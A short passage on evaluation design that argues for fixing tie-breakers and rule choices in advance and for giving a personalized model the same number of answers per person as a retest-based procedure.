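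The tie-breaker and the choice of which rules to include therefore settle the hardest cases. Choosing both in advance prevents a developer from seeing the winners first, but somebody still has to justify the choices. Retests also can't detect when someone consistently misreads a question.

A test of the whole procedure should give every method the same number of answers from each person. If the procedure uses 20 of its 60 questions for retests, a personalized model should get answers to 60 different questions, because the 20 additional questions might help it more than the retests help the procedure.
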